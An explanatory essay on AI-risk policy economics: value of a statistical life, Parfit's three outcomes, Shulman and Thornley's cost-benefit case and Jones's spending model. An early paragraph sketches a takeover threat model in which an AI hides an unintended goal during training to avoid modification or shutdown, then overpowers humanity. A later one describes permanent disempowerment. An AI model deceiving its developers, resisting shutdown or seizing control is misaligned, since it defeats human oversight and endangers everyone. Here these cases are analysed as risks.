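# Does the policy case for reducing AI risk depend on human extinction, or is mass death enough?

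## What extinction, mass death and the value of a statistical life mean

Advocates of government action on artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that advanced systems could kill everyone. Some economists and philosophers think the case for action doesn't depend on that warning. Governments already spend money to prevent deaths from road accidents and dirty air, and they use a standard method to value each death prevented. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply that method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing, because billions of people now alive might die.

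Their conclusion raises the question of whether preventing extinction is worth more than preventing mass death. Suppose a government can fund one of two safety programmes at the same price. One removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that would kill everyone. The other removes the same chance of one that would kill 90% of people and leave the rest to rebuild. Should the government be willing to pay more for the first?

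If we count only deaths among 330 million Americans, the programme against extinction prevents 330,000 deaths on average and the programme against mass death prevents 297,000. The government should therefore pay about 11% more for the first programme. Many people feel that extinction is worse than mass death by a much wider margin. They may be right, but the reason would have to be something other than the number of people killed.

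### Deaths, lost futures and lost control

Extinction means the death of every human being. Mass death means the death of a large share of humanity, up to nearly everyone. A disaster's mortality share is the fraction of a population it kills, so the two disasters above have mortality shares of 1 and 0.9.

Shulman and Thornley sketch how AI could cause human extinction. Developers train a system by rewarding some of its outputs, and the system picks up a goal they did not intend. If it is capable enough, it has a reason to perform well in training and hide that goal, since developers would otherwise modify it or shut it down. It waits until AI systems together are strong enough to defeat any human response. If those systems then killed everyone who might get in their way, humans would go extinct, because anyone might get in their way.

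AI could cause mass death in less exotic ways, such as by starting a nuclear war. Several of the reports that Shulman and Thornley draw on urge governments to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. If a government ignored this advice, its system could mistake a false alarm for an attack and set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that smoke from burning cities would then reduce temperatures and rainfall, causing a famine that would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman thinks the number would be lower but still in the billions, and some climate researchers doubt that the smoke would affect the climate so much. Even on Rodriguez's estimate, billions of people would survive.

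Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for any event that kills at least 5 billion people. World population should stay under 9 billion until 2035, so such an event before then would kill at least 5/9 of people, or about 56%. Both extinction and a war that leaves three billion survivors would qualify. The definition doesn't depend on what happens to the survivors.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event does not qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition Shulman and Thornley adopt, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. His estimates imply that roughly one in fifty such wars would be an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe caused by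 AI could also fall short of extinction. For example, a pathogen designed with an AI system's help could kill 95% of people and leave the survivors too few and too scattered ever to rebuild an industrial society.

Unlike the other outcomes, permanent disempowerment may not involve any deaths. Humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Companies, armies and ministries might hand decisions to AI systems because they decide faster and more cheaply, until people have no way to take those decisions back. The population could be healthy and even rich. This would still be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if humanity lost its long-term potential, but it would not be a global catastrophe on Shulman and Thornley's definition if nobody died.

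Published probabilities often combine these outcomes. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction *or* humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment, so the figure is not a 5% chance that everybody dies. Ord's estimate for AI, 10% over a century, is also for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. Shulman and Thornley use it alongside his figures for engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%). Treating the three risks as independent, they get about an 83% chance of escaping all three, and so a risk of *global* catastrophe of at least 17%. That figure holds only if an AI existential catastrophe would nearly always kill 5 billion people or more. Someone who thinks disempowerment without mass death is a likely form of AI catastrophe should use a smaller number for AI.

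### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and 99% or between 99% and 100%. Most later writers use this form of the comparison.

Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is a further 80 million. Parfit believed the second difference is much greater. He noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole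 possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, taking 5,000 years out of a billion). A war that kills everyone would end this history, while a war that kills 99% would interrupt it. Parfit thought that people who care about total happiness and people who care about science, art and moral progress could both agree with him, for different reasons.

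Parfit's argument depends on the surviving 1% recovering. Eighty million people are far more than enough to repopulate the planet given time, but if they never rebuilt anything like a civilisation, the war would already have destroyed most of what Parfit worried about losing, and extinction would add less to the loss. Recovery is at least a natural assumption after a nuclear war, because the war is over and the weapons are spent. The aftermath might be much the same if people used an AI system to start a war or spread a disease. But if the AI system itself killed 99% of people to get them out of its way, it would presumably still be there afterwards, and it is hard to see why it would let the survivors rebuild. Mass death in that kind of disaster may tend to lead to extinction or disempowerment, which makes recovery less likely than it is after a war.

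*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. It asked 257 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The 213 who ranked them in the expected order, from no catastrophe as best to 100% as worst, were then asked which gap was greater. Only 50 of them (23%) chose the gap between 80% and 100%, and the share in an American sample was 19%. Parfit was therefore right about most people. Using 80% instead of his 99% doesn't weaken the finding, because it should have made his own answer easier to reach. The last step now includes a fifth of all deaths instead of a hundredth.

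Those answers changed considerably when participants were told about the long-term future. Schubert and colleagues gave another British group the same outcomes, but added that humanity could go on to a long future after a catastrophe that left survivors and could not do so after extinction. In this group, 50% judged the last step, to extinction, to be the greater. When participants were told that the long future would be better than today in every conceivable way, 77% did. The American figures were 39% and 67%. The researchers' interpretation is that people who give the common answer are thinking about the victims and have not considered the future. But mentioning the future also invites participants to take it into account, and nobody can promise the wonderful future that the second version treated as certain. The experiment does rule out the idea that the public has weighed the long-term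 future and found it unimportant.

### Putting a price on risk

To judge whether a safety programme is worth its cost, a government can use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses benefits and costs in money. The value of a statistical life (VSL) converts deaths avoided into dollars. The name is unfortunate, because the VSL is the value of small reductions in the risk of death spread over many people, not the value of a particular person's life.

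Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody knows whose life the money would save, and nobody has agreed to die for $10 million, which most people would refuse to do at any price. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) uses the same numbers to explain the idea. It also assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk, so a person who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $2,000 to remove one twice as large. The Department warns that this proportionality fails once the payment takes up a substantial part of a person's income, and a constant VSL is then no longer appropriate.

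In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, which critics widely thought too low because people value their relatives for more than their salaries. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein 2013) gives the modern justification for using what people would pay instead. Suppose everyone in a society would pay at most $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million. A regulation that removes the risk but adds $100 to each water bill forces people to buy something for more than it is worth to them, when they would rather spend the $100 on food, schooling or removing a bigger risk. If they know what they are doing, the regulation leaves them worse off.

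Sunstein limits this argument to cases in which the people who get the protection also pay for it. Where poor workers gain safety and richer customers pay, a rule can do more good than harm even when its costs in dollars exceed its benefits. With spending to prevent an AI catastrophe, the people who pay and the people protected are largely the same, because a disaster that kills most people threatens nearly every taxpayer. The argument still doesn't fit perfectly, because taxpayers differ in income and a poor person's low willingness to pay may only show that she has little money.

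Economists use wages and surveys to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and the difference shows how much workers demand for taking the risk. If employers have to pay workers $900 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the VSL is $9 million. Wage data have the advantage of reflecting real choices with real money. But people choose jobs for many reasons, so it takes statistical work to isolate the part of the wage that pays for danger, and the method assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Surveys avoid the first problem because researchers can describe a risk exactly and ask only about that. However, the answers are hypothetical, and the Department of Transportation notes that they have not reliably risen in proportion to the size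 of the risk.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. In one group of early wage studies that Sunstein lists, they range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. When the Department of Transportation revised its method in 2013, it followed five economists' advice to use only recent wage studies based on a full census of fatal workplace injuries. It found fifteen and excluded six, two of them because their values were implausibly high (one was $36 million in 2012 dollars). It averaged the other nine and got $9.1 million.

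The current figure is derived from that one. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, the VSL is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department has not re-estimated it since 2013; the increase since then reflects growth in prices and real incomes. Shulman and Thornley use the 2021 value of $11.8 million and, for cautious estimates, the low end of the Department's range for that year, about $7 million. Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of two even if the method is sound. An error of that size would matter much more for a road scheme that barely breaks even than for a programme whose benefits are ten times its costs.

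The Department applies the same value to people of every age and income. Sunstein argues that in his easy cases the value should vary, because people differ in how much they will pay to reduce a risk and fear some risks more than others. For a disaster that kills people of every age and income in the same week, a single average is a reasonable shortcut as long as only one country's deaths are counted.

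### Later benefits and other countries' citizens

Agencies also discount future benefits, partly because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. They divide a benefit by 1 plus the discount rate, once for each year of delay. A dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 51 cents today at a 7% rate, 74 cents at 3%, and 82 cents at 2%.

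The choice of discount rate is political as well as technical. The US government sets its rate in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, and in 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, an environmental data group that favours the lower rate. The budget office rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

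Over a decade, the difference between these rates changes an answer by less than a factor of two, but over a century it can change it by a factor of more than 100. A death prevented a hundred years from now, valued at today's $14.2 million, counts for about $2 million at 2%, about $740,000 at 3% and about $16,000 at 7%. If incomes keep growing, the VSL will grow too and offset some of this discounting. A constant yearly benefit that lasts forever has a present value equal to one year's benefit divided by the discount rate, so even a future as long as Parfit's billion years is worth only about 33 years of benefits at 3% and about 14 at 7%. An analyst who discounts at the usual rates therefore gives the far future almost no weight before considering whether future people matter.

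The value of preventing a disaster also depends on whose deaths are counted. National agencies mostly count their own country's residents, on the reasoning that those are the people who pay. Shulman and Thornley do the same and count only 330 million Americans, which leaves out roughly 24 of every 25 people that a global disaster would threaten. They treat foreign lives as a further reason to act and as an argument for sharing the cost, since a programme too expensive for the United States alone could be worthwhile for a group of countries that all gain from it. A wider count has some precedent, since the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

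Extending the count from 330 million Americans to 8 billion people worldwide also means adjusting the VSL for income, because willingness to pay rises with it. The Department of Transportation reviewed studies with different estimates of how fast willingness to pay rises. On one estimate, the VSL rises in proportion to income, so a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of about $1.4 million. On another, it rises about half as fast, and the same country would have a VSL of about $4 million. In a world total built this way, a poor person's death counts for a small fraction of a rich person's. Many people find that repellent when the subject is who should survive, but it follows directly from basing the VSL on what people would pay.

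### One sum for every severity

All of this fits into one line:

Benefit = cut in probability × (mortality share × population × VSL + value placed on future people)

The cut in probability is how much less likely the policy makes the disaster. Mortality share times population gives the number of deaths if it happens, and multiplying by the VSL converts them into dollars. The last term is any additional loss a government assigns to the people who will never live because of the disaster. If a government counts this loss at all, it is large for an existential catastrophe and close to zero when survivors recover. If the benefit comes years from now, the analyst discounts it as above. For a policy that makes several kinds of disaster less likely, the analyst calculates the benefit for each and adds them up.

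At the 2025 VSL, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be valued at about $4.7 quadrillion. The table shows the undiscounted value of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points at different mortality shares. The last two columns assume that survivors recover and that the future is lost only in extinction. For illustration, one column values that future at 0.1 times the value of all current American lives, and the other at 10 times.

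| Mortality share | Expected US deaths prevented | Benefit, future people at zero | Benefit, future at a tenth of present lives | Benefit, future at ten times present lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 165,000 | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 90% | 297,000 | $4.2 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| 99% | 326,700 | $4.6 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| 100% | 330,000 | $4.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $51.5 trillion |

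If future people are given no value, extinction is 1% worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the value of a statistical life. For a $10 billion programme, the smallest cut in probability that would justify the cost is about 1 in 470,000 if the disaster would kill everyone and about 1 in 420,000 if it would kill 90%. Nobody can estimate the effect of AI safety spending precisely enough to distinguish between the two.

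When the value placed on future people is large, the loss in the bottom row is much greater than in the others. Going from peace to 99% dead loses 0.99 of all present lives, and going from 99% to 100% loses the remaining 0.01 plus the future. Parfit is therefore right that the second step is the greater loss only if the future is worth more than 0.98 of all present lives. For the 80% version that Schubert and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.6. Someone could value future generations quite highly, say at half of all present lives, and still give the common answer to both versions, that the first step is the greater loss.

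The formula leaves out permanent disempowerment. If AI systems take control and kill nobody, the mortality share is zero, so the term for people now alive is also zero, and a government that valued only deaths would pay nothing to prevent the takeover. Very few citizens would agree that permanently losing all say over their own future is no loss to them, so a full count of present people's interests needs a separate term for it. The wage premium for dangerous work is no guide to its size.

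## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for people now alive

### Earlier attempts

Before Shulman and Thornley, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He analyzed four risks: asteroid impacts, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and a particle accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific work away.

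Posner worked backwards from existing budgets, a method that Parson (2007) reviews critically in *The Big One*. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the cost of the disaster to get the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability is much higher, governments should spend more. Spending on dangerous asteroids was about $4 million a year. Posner put the cost of an extinction-level strike at $600 trillion by doubling 6 billion deaths to include people who would never be born and valuing each life at $50,000. On that figure the spending was about right. He then considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, which he expected about once in 250,000 years. Here he valued each life at $2 million, which made the expected yearly loss about 3,000 times the budget.

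Posner's argument for spending more on asteroids therefore rested on the risk of mass death, and the risk of extinction added nothing to it. This is partly because he made an odd assumption, valuing lives at a small fraction of the usual figure when the yearly risk was below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. If every life is valued at $2 million, the extinction-level strike costs eight times as much as the smaller one. But it is at least 200 times less likely, so the smaller strike still accounts for most of the expected loss.

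The economist Jason Matheny gives future people much more weight. His *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, counting the value of all future human lives as the benefit. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, place his paper among several analyses that depend on the loss of future generations, including later ones on climate change and pandemics. Such calculations can justify implausibly high spending. In a much more extreme example than Matheny's, RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) values 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each, which would justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy.

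Shulman and Thornley criticise Matheny for comparing a cost per life that counts future lives with thresholds from standard cost-benefit analysis. If governments funded everything that passed this test, they would spend more than most citizens would accept.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post written when the world had 7.6 billion people, counts only people already alive. Their average age was 38 and life expectancy was 70.5, so extinction would make them lose about 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years of life in total. The post concludes that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be very cost-effective. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is similar, but it uses a government's own valuation of life, so the benefits can be compared directly with the cost of a programme.

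### From a 17% risk to a $646 billion benefit

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates, which together imply a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of the world's people, an American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is at least 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans will die of something else in that time, which lowers the figure to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley calculate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

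They then list things the US government could do about it. Most concern disease, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, they suggest measures such as taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and giving international inspectors more capacity. For AI, they propose funding research on making powerful systems do what people intend, understanding how neural networks work, and designing the rules and institutions that should govern AI development. The costs they can identify add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

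In their cautious calculation, this package cuts the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per statistical life. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years leaves about $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

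Some of these benefits would go to children born during the decade. If the United States avoided a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American years of life saved would belong to people who were alive in 2025. Shulman and Thornley therefore count 80% of the $646 billion, or about $517 billion, as the benefit to Americans now alive, which is still 1.3 times the cost.

This thin margin can disappear if we value lives differently. Health economists often count years of life in good health instead of lives. At $100,000 per such year, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the package is worth about $412 billion, and 80% of that is $330 billion, which is below their $400 billion ceiling. At the $50,000 that American researchers often cite, the package would be worth $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley think that threshold is too low because nobody has updated it for inflation or income growth since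 the 1990s. They also believe many individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

### Their preferred inputs

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. If we also use the Department of Transportation's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

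The ratio rises from 1.6 to 20 because the larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher value of life by about 1.7, and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. The last two changes are standard options in government analysis, and those two alone would together bring the ratio to about 4. The rest of the increase depends on how much the package would reduce the risk, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

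Their calculation also leaves out disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, which the same measures would make less likely. It treats a death in a nuclear winter as no worse than a death on the road, although official bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones. It also assumes that the government pays ten years of costs on the first day. If the government paid $32 billion a year instead, the package would have a present value of about $224 billion at a 7% discount rate, and even the cautious estimate of the benefit would be nearly three times that.

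### How good is the 0.1-point estimate?

Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room to defend the 0.1-point cut in full, so they illustrate it instead. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, which differ in the things we are uncertain about in proportion to how likely each possibility is. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar, and it does sound low, but it is a judgement that no experiment or historical record could confirm, since a global catastrophe has never happened.

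To see how wrong the estimates could be, we can calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a given cost. On the cautious inputs, a $400 billion package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. With the higher value of life and the 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 1 in 4,000. If the package cut the risk by only 1 in 10,000, its costs would exceed its benefits on either set of inputs.

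This part of the calculation doesn't use the 17% figure. The benefit depends on how many percentage points the risk falls, and the original level of risk matters only for judging whether such a fall is believable. If the base risk is 1.85%, a 0.1-point cut removes about one-twentieth of it, and a 0.5-point cut removes more than a quarter. If the real risk were ten times lower, a 0.1-point cut would have to remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe.

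The estimates behind the 17% are getting old. Ord published his in 2020, and the others that Shulman and Thornley cite for AI date from 2021 and 2022. When they updated their 2023 draft for publication in 2025, they changed only one risk forecast. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had lowered the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100, from 9.6% to 7.6%. Metaculus's 11% for thermonuclear war before 2070 and all the estimates for AI stayed the same.

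The AI estimates are the most likely to need revision, because Ord assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120 when he put the risk at 10%. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of a similar milestone by 2059. If human-level AI comes early, much more of the risk falls in the near future than an even spread over a century implies. If half of Ord's 10% fell in the next ten years, AI alone would pose a 5% risk this decade, nearly three times the 1.85% that Shulman and Thornley use for all three dangers together. They also consider the opposite possibility, that the critical period for AI and pandemics is more than a decade away, and reply that the world will probably be better prepared by then.

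Another check is how much risk reduction funders of work on existential risk expect for their money. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* collected several such thresholds, and the median was equivalent to a cut of about 0.02 percentage points per billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, a cut of 0.1 points for $400 billion, works out at 0.00025 points per billion, nearly 90 times less, which makes it look modest. But the funders' rate can't hold for the whole $400 billion, since it would imply a cut of almost 9 points when the total risk this decade is under 2, so it is better evidence about the first few billion dollars than about the package.

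Another weak point is the assumption that Americans are as likely to die as anyone else. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would hit Americans directly, but in a famine or a pandemic, people in a rich country that exports food might do better than most. If Americans were half as likely to die as the average person, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the package would cost. With the preferred inputs, the benefit would still easily exceed the cost.

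### Items that might fail when the average passes

In the online discussion of Shulman and Thornley's 2023 draft, Ord objected that cost-benefit analysis is about whether each additional dollar is worth spending, and a government can fund only part of the package. If the package only just passes on average and some parts are much better than others, the worst parts must fail. Parson similarly criticized Posner for comparing total spending with total risk, since the right amount to spend on even a terrible risk is zero if nothing can reduce it.

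Suppose the best $200 billion of the package achieves 90% of the 0.1-point cut. On the cautious inputs, that half is worth about $581 billion and the other half about $65 billion. The government should then fund only the first half, even though the whole package passes the cost-benefit test. On these inputs, the second $200 billion is worth spending only if it contributes at least 31% of the total effect.

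Shulman and Thornley accepted the point but replied that their main calculation is cautious at nearly every step, and that on more reasonable assumptions each measure would plausibly pass on its own. They then added the paragraph with the 20-to-1 ratio to the draft. On that paragraph's inputs, the second $200 billion needs to contribute only about 2.5% of the effect to justify its cost. This is a good answer if you accept the 0.5-point cut. It is less reassuring if you doubt that number, and Shulman and Thornley argue elsewhere in the chapter that extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns.

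With the cautious inputs, the table below shows how much each part of the package, on its own, would have to cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade to justify its cost.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Share of cost | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the 2023 Biden budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion | 55% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 38% | 1 in 5,300 |
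| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.3% | 1 in 810,000 |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion | 3% | 1 in 65,000 |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 3% | 1 in 65,000 |

The two large pandemic items account for 93% of the cost and need the largest risk reductions to justify it. On Ord's figures, the existential risk from engineered pandemics is only about 0.3% per decade, so each item would have to remove between 6% and 9% of that risk. The risk of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is higher, because the existential risk figure leaves out those from which humanity could recover.

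But these items have another justification, which doesn't depend on preventing billions of deaths. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. If they are right that such a cut is easily achievable, preventing pandemics like COVID-19 is enough to justify the most expensive part of their package, regardless of the debate about extinction and mass death.

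Ord also pointed out that the case is weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the $11.8 million figure. The benefits to Britain would therefore be about 25 times smaller than those to America. If Britain paid for the whole package alone, it would get back about 11 cents on the dollar using the cautious estimate of the package's effect and a 7% discount rate, or about 80 cents using the preferred inputs.

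Shulman and Thornley's solution is for countries to share the cost, as they would also have to for a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 points. Ord objected that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they are in everyone's interest, and that relying on them would weaken the claim that governments need only cost-benefit analysis. Thornley agreed, but saw one cause for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis showed that the treaty was worthwhile for the United States alone and even better if others joined.

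Finally, Ord noted that officials tend to distrust speculative estimates when a large funding decision depends on them. Thornley agreed that this is a major problem, but said that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is true, though it gives an official no way to tell whether a particular estimate is biased.

### AI's small share of the package

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Shulman and Thornley's calculation but about 3% of the cost. On Ord's numbers, the existential risk from AI is about 1.05% per decade. A $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces that risk by roughly 1/680. If only half of AI existential catastrophes would also kill billions of people, the programme would have to reduce the risk by 1/340. Both thresholds are far lower than the one the whole package has to meet, so doubts about the expensive pandemic measures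 are no reason to reject the AI spending.

Shulman and Thornley's package would also greatly increase spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They put current spending at less than $100 million a year, apparently from all sources, based on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The only US government programme they mention is $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research. Their package includes up to $1 billion a year for AI, and the full amount would be at least ten times their estimate of current spending. That estimate is probably too low today, because several governments have founded AI safety institutes since 2020. But even if spending had grown to $500 million a year, another $1 billion would still triple it.

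The $10 billion pays for research and work on governance, and it is hard to say how much risk these can remove. Shulman and Thornley say that preventing an AI disaster probably also requires cautious deployment, with enough time for testing, and they worry that competition between companies and countries will lead to too little caution. Their estimate doesn't include the cost of going slower. If a safety programme works mainly by delaying useful systems, it costs much more than its research budget, and the one part in 680 would no longer be the right test.

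## Jones's model of how much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package of measures is worth its price, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the budget for AI safety should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) counts only people now alive in its main calculation. Its baseline answer is 15.8% of American GDP every year for a decade, or nearly $5 trillion a year, which is more than 100 times the annual spending in Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, ten-year package.

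Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States and had a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. As people cut back on work, travel and shopping, the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is at least 0.3%, so a comparable sacrifice to prevent one could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large loss of output when many lives are in danger, but it is a poor guide to the right amount. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks the 4% was optimal. Also, the 0.3% measures the deaths that happened even though people cut back. The benefit of cutting back was the deaths it prevented, which are much harder to count. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that avoiding the pandemic's deaths altogether would have been worth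 28% of GDP, at a mortality rate of 0.44%.

His second argument uses the VSL. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The money buys the rest of a life, perhaps forty years or more, and people could pay in instalments. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. But this figure is for removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones needs a model of what the spending would achieve.

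### One agent and ten dangerous years

The model has a single agent who stands for the average American. She divides her income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the probability that it does, δ(x), falls as she spends more. If she survives, she gets the rest of her life, which has value V. She multiplies V by a discount factor β because it comes later. She chooses x to maximise

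u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption. She is selfish, and extinction matters to her only because it includes her own death. A disaster that killed half the population would worry her just as much if it were twice as likely.

Another dollar for safety costs her the satisfaction that the dollar would otherwise have bought, u′(c). In return she gets a slightly better chance of living out her life, worth −δ′(x)βV. She should keep spending until the two are equal, so that u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. If we multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c, we get Jones's main equation:

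s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income she spends on safety. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk, and v is the value of the rest of her life in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η and 1% for δ. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so with these values she should spend a little under 2% of her income on safety.

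That is only a first estimate, because η and δ both change as spending grows. To go further, Jones needs a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a fraction φ of it, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. The removable part shrinks as total spending Nx rises (N people each spend x), and α determines how fast. Because α is hard to interpret, Jones replaces it with ξ, the share of the removable risk that the country would eliminate by spending a year's GDP on safety.

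His baseline sets δ₀ at 1%, φ at one half, ξ at one half and the period at ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He discounts the future at about 1% a year. He also assumes that losing consumption hurts more as less of it remains, which stops the agent from giving up everything. This is an advantage over multiplying the risk by the VSL, which treats every dollar as equally easy to give up.

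### 15.8% of GDP, and how the answer moves

With these inputs, the agent spends 15.8% of her income on safety in each of the ten years, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
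| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
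| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Agent also values one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The agent spends less than the baseline both when spending does little to reduce risk (7.2%) and when it is very effective (12.5%). In the second case, she spends less because she has removed most of the removable risk before her spending reaches the baseline. Only the last row includes future people. Jones adds a generation the same size as the present one and values each member's life at twice an average adult's remaining life, since they would have their whole lives ahead of them.

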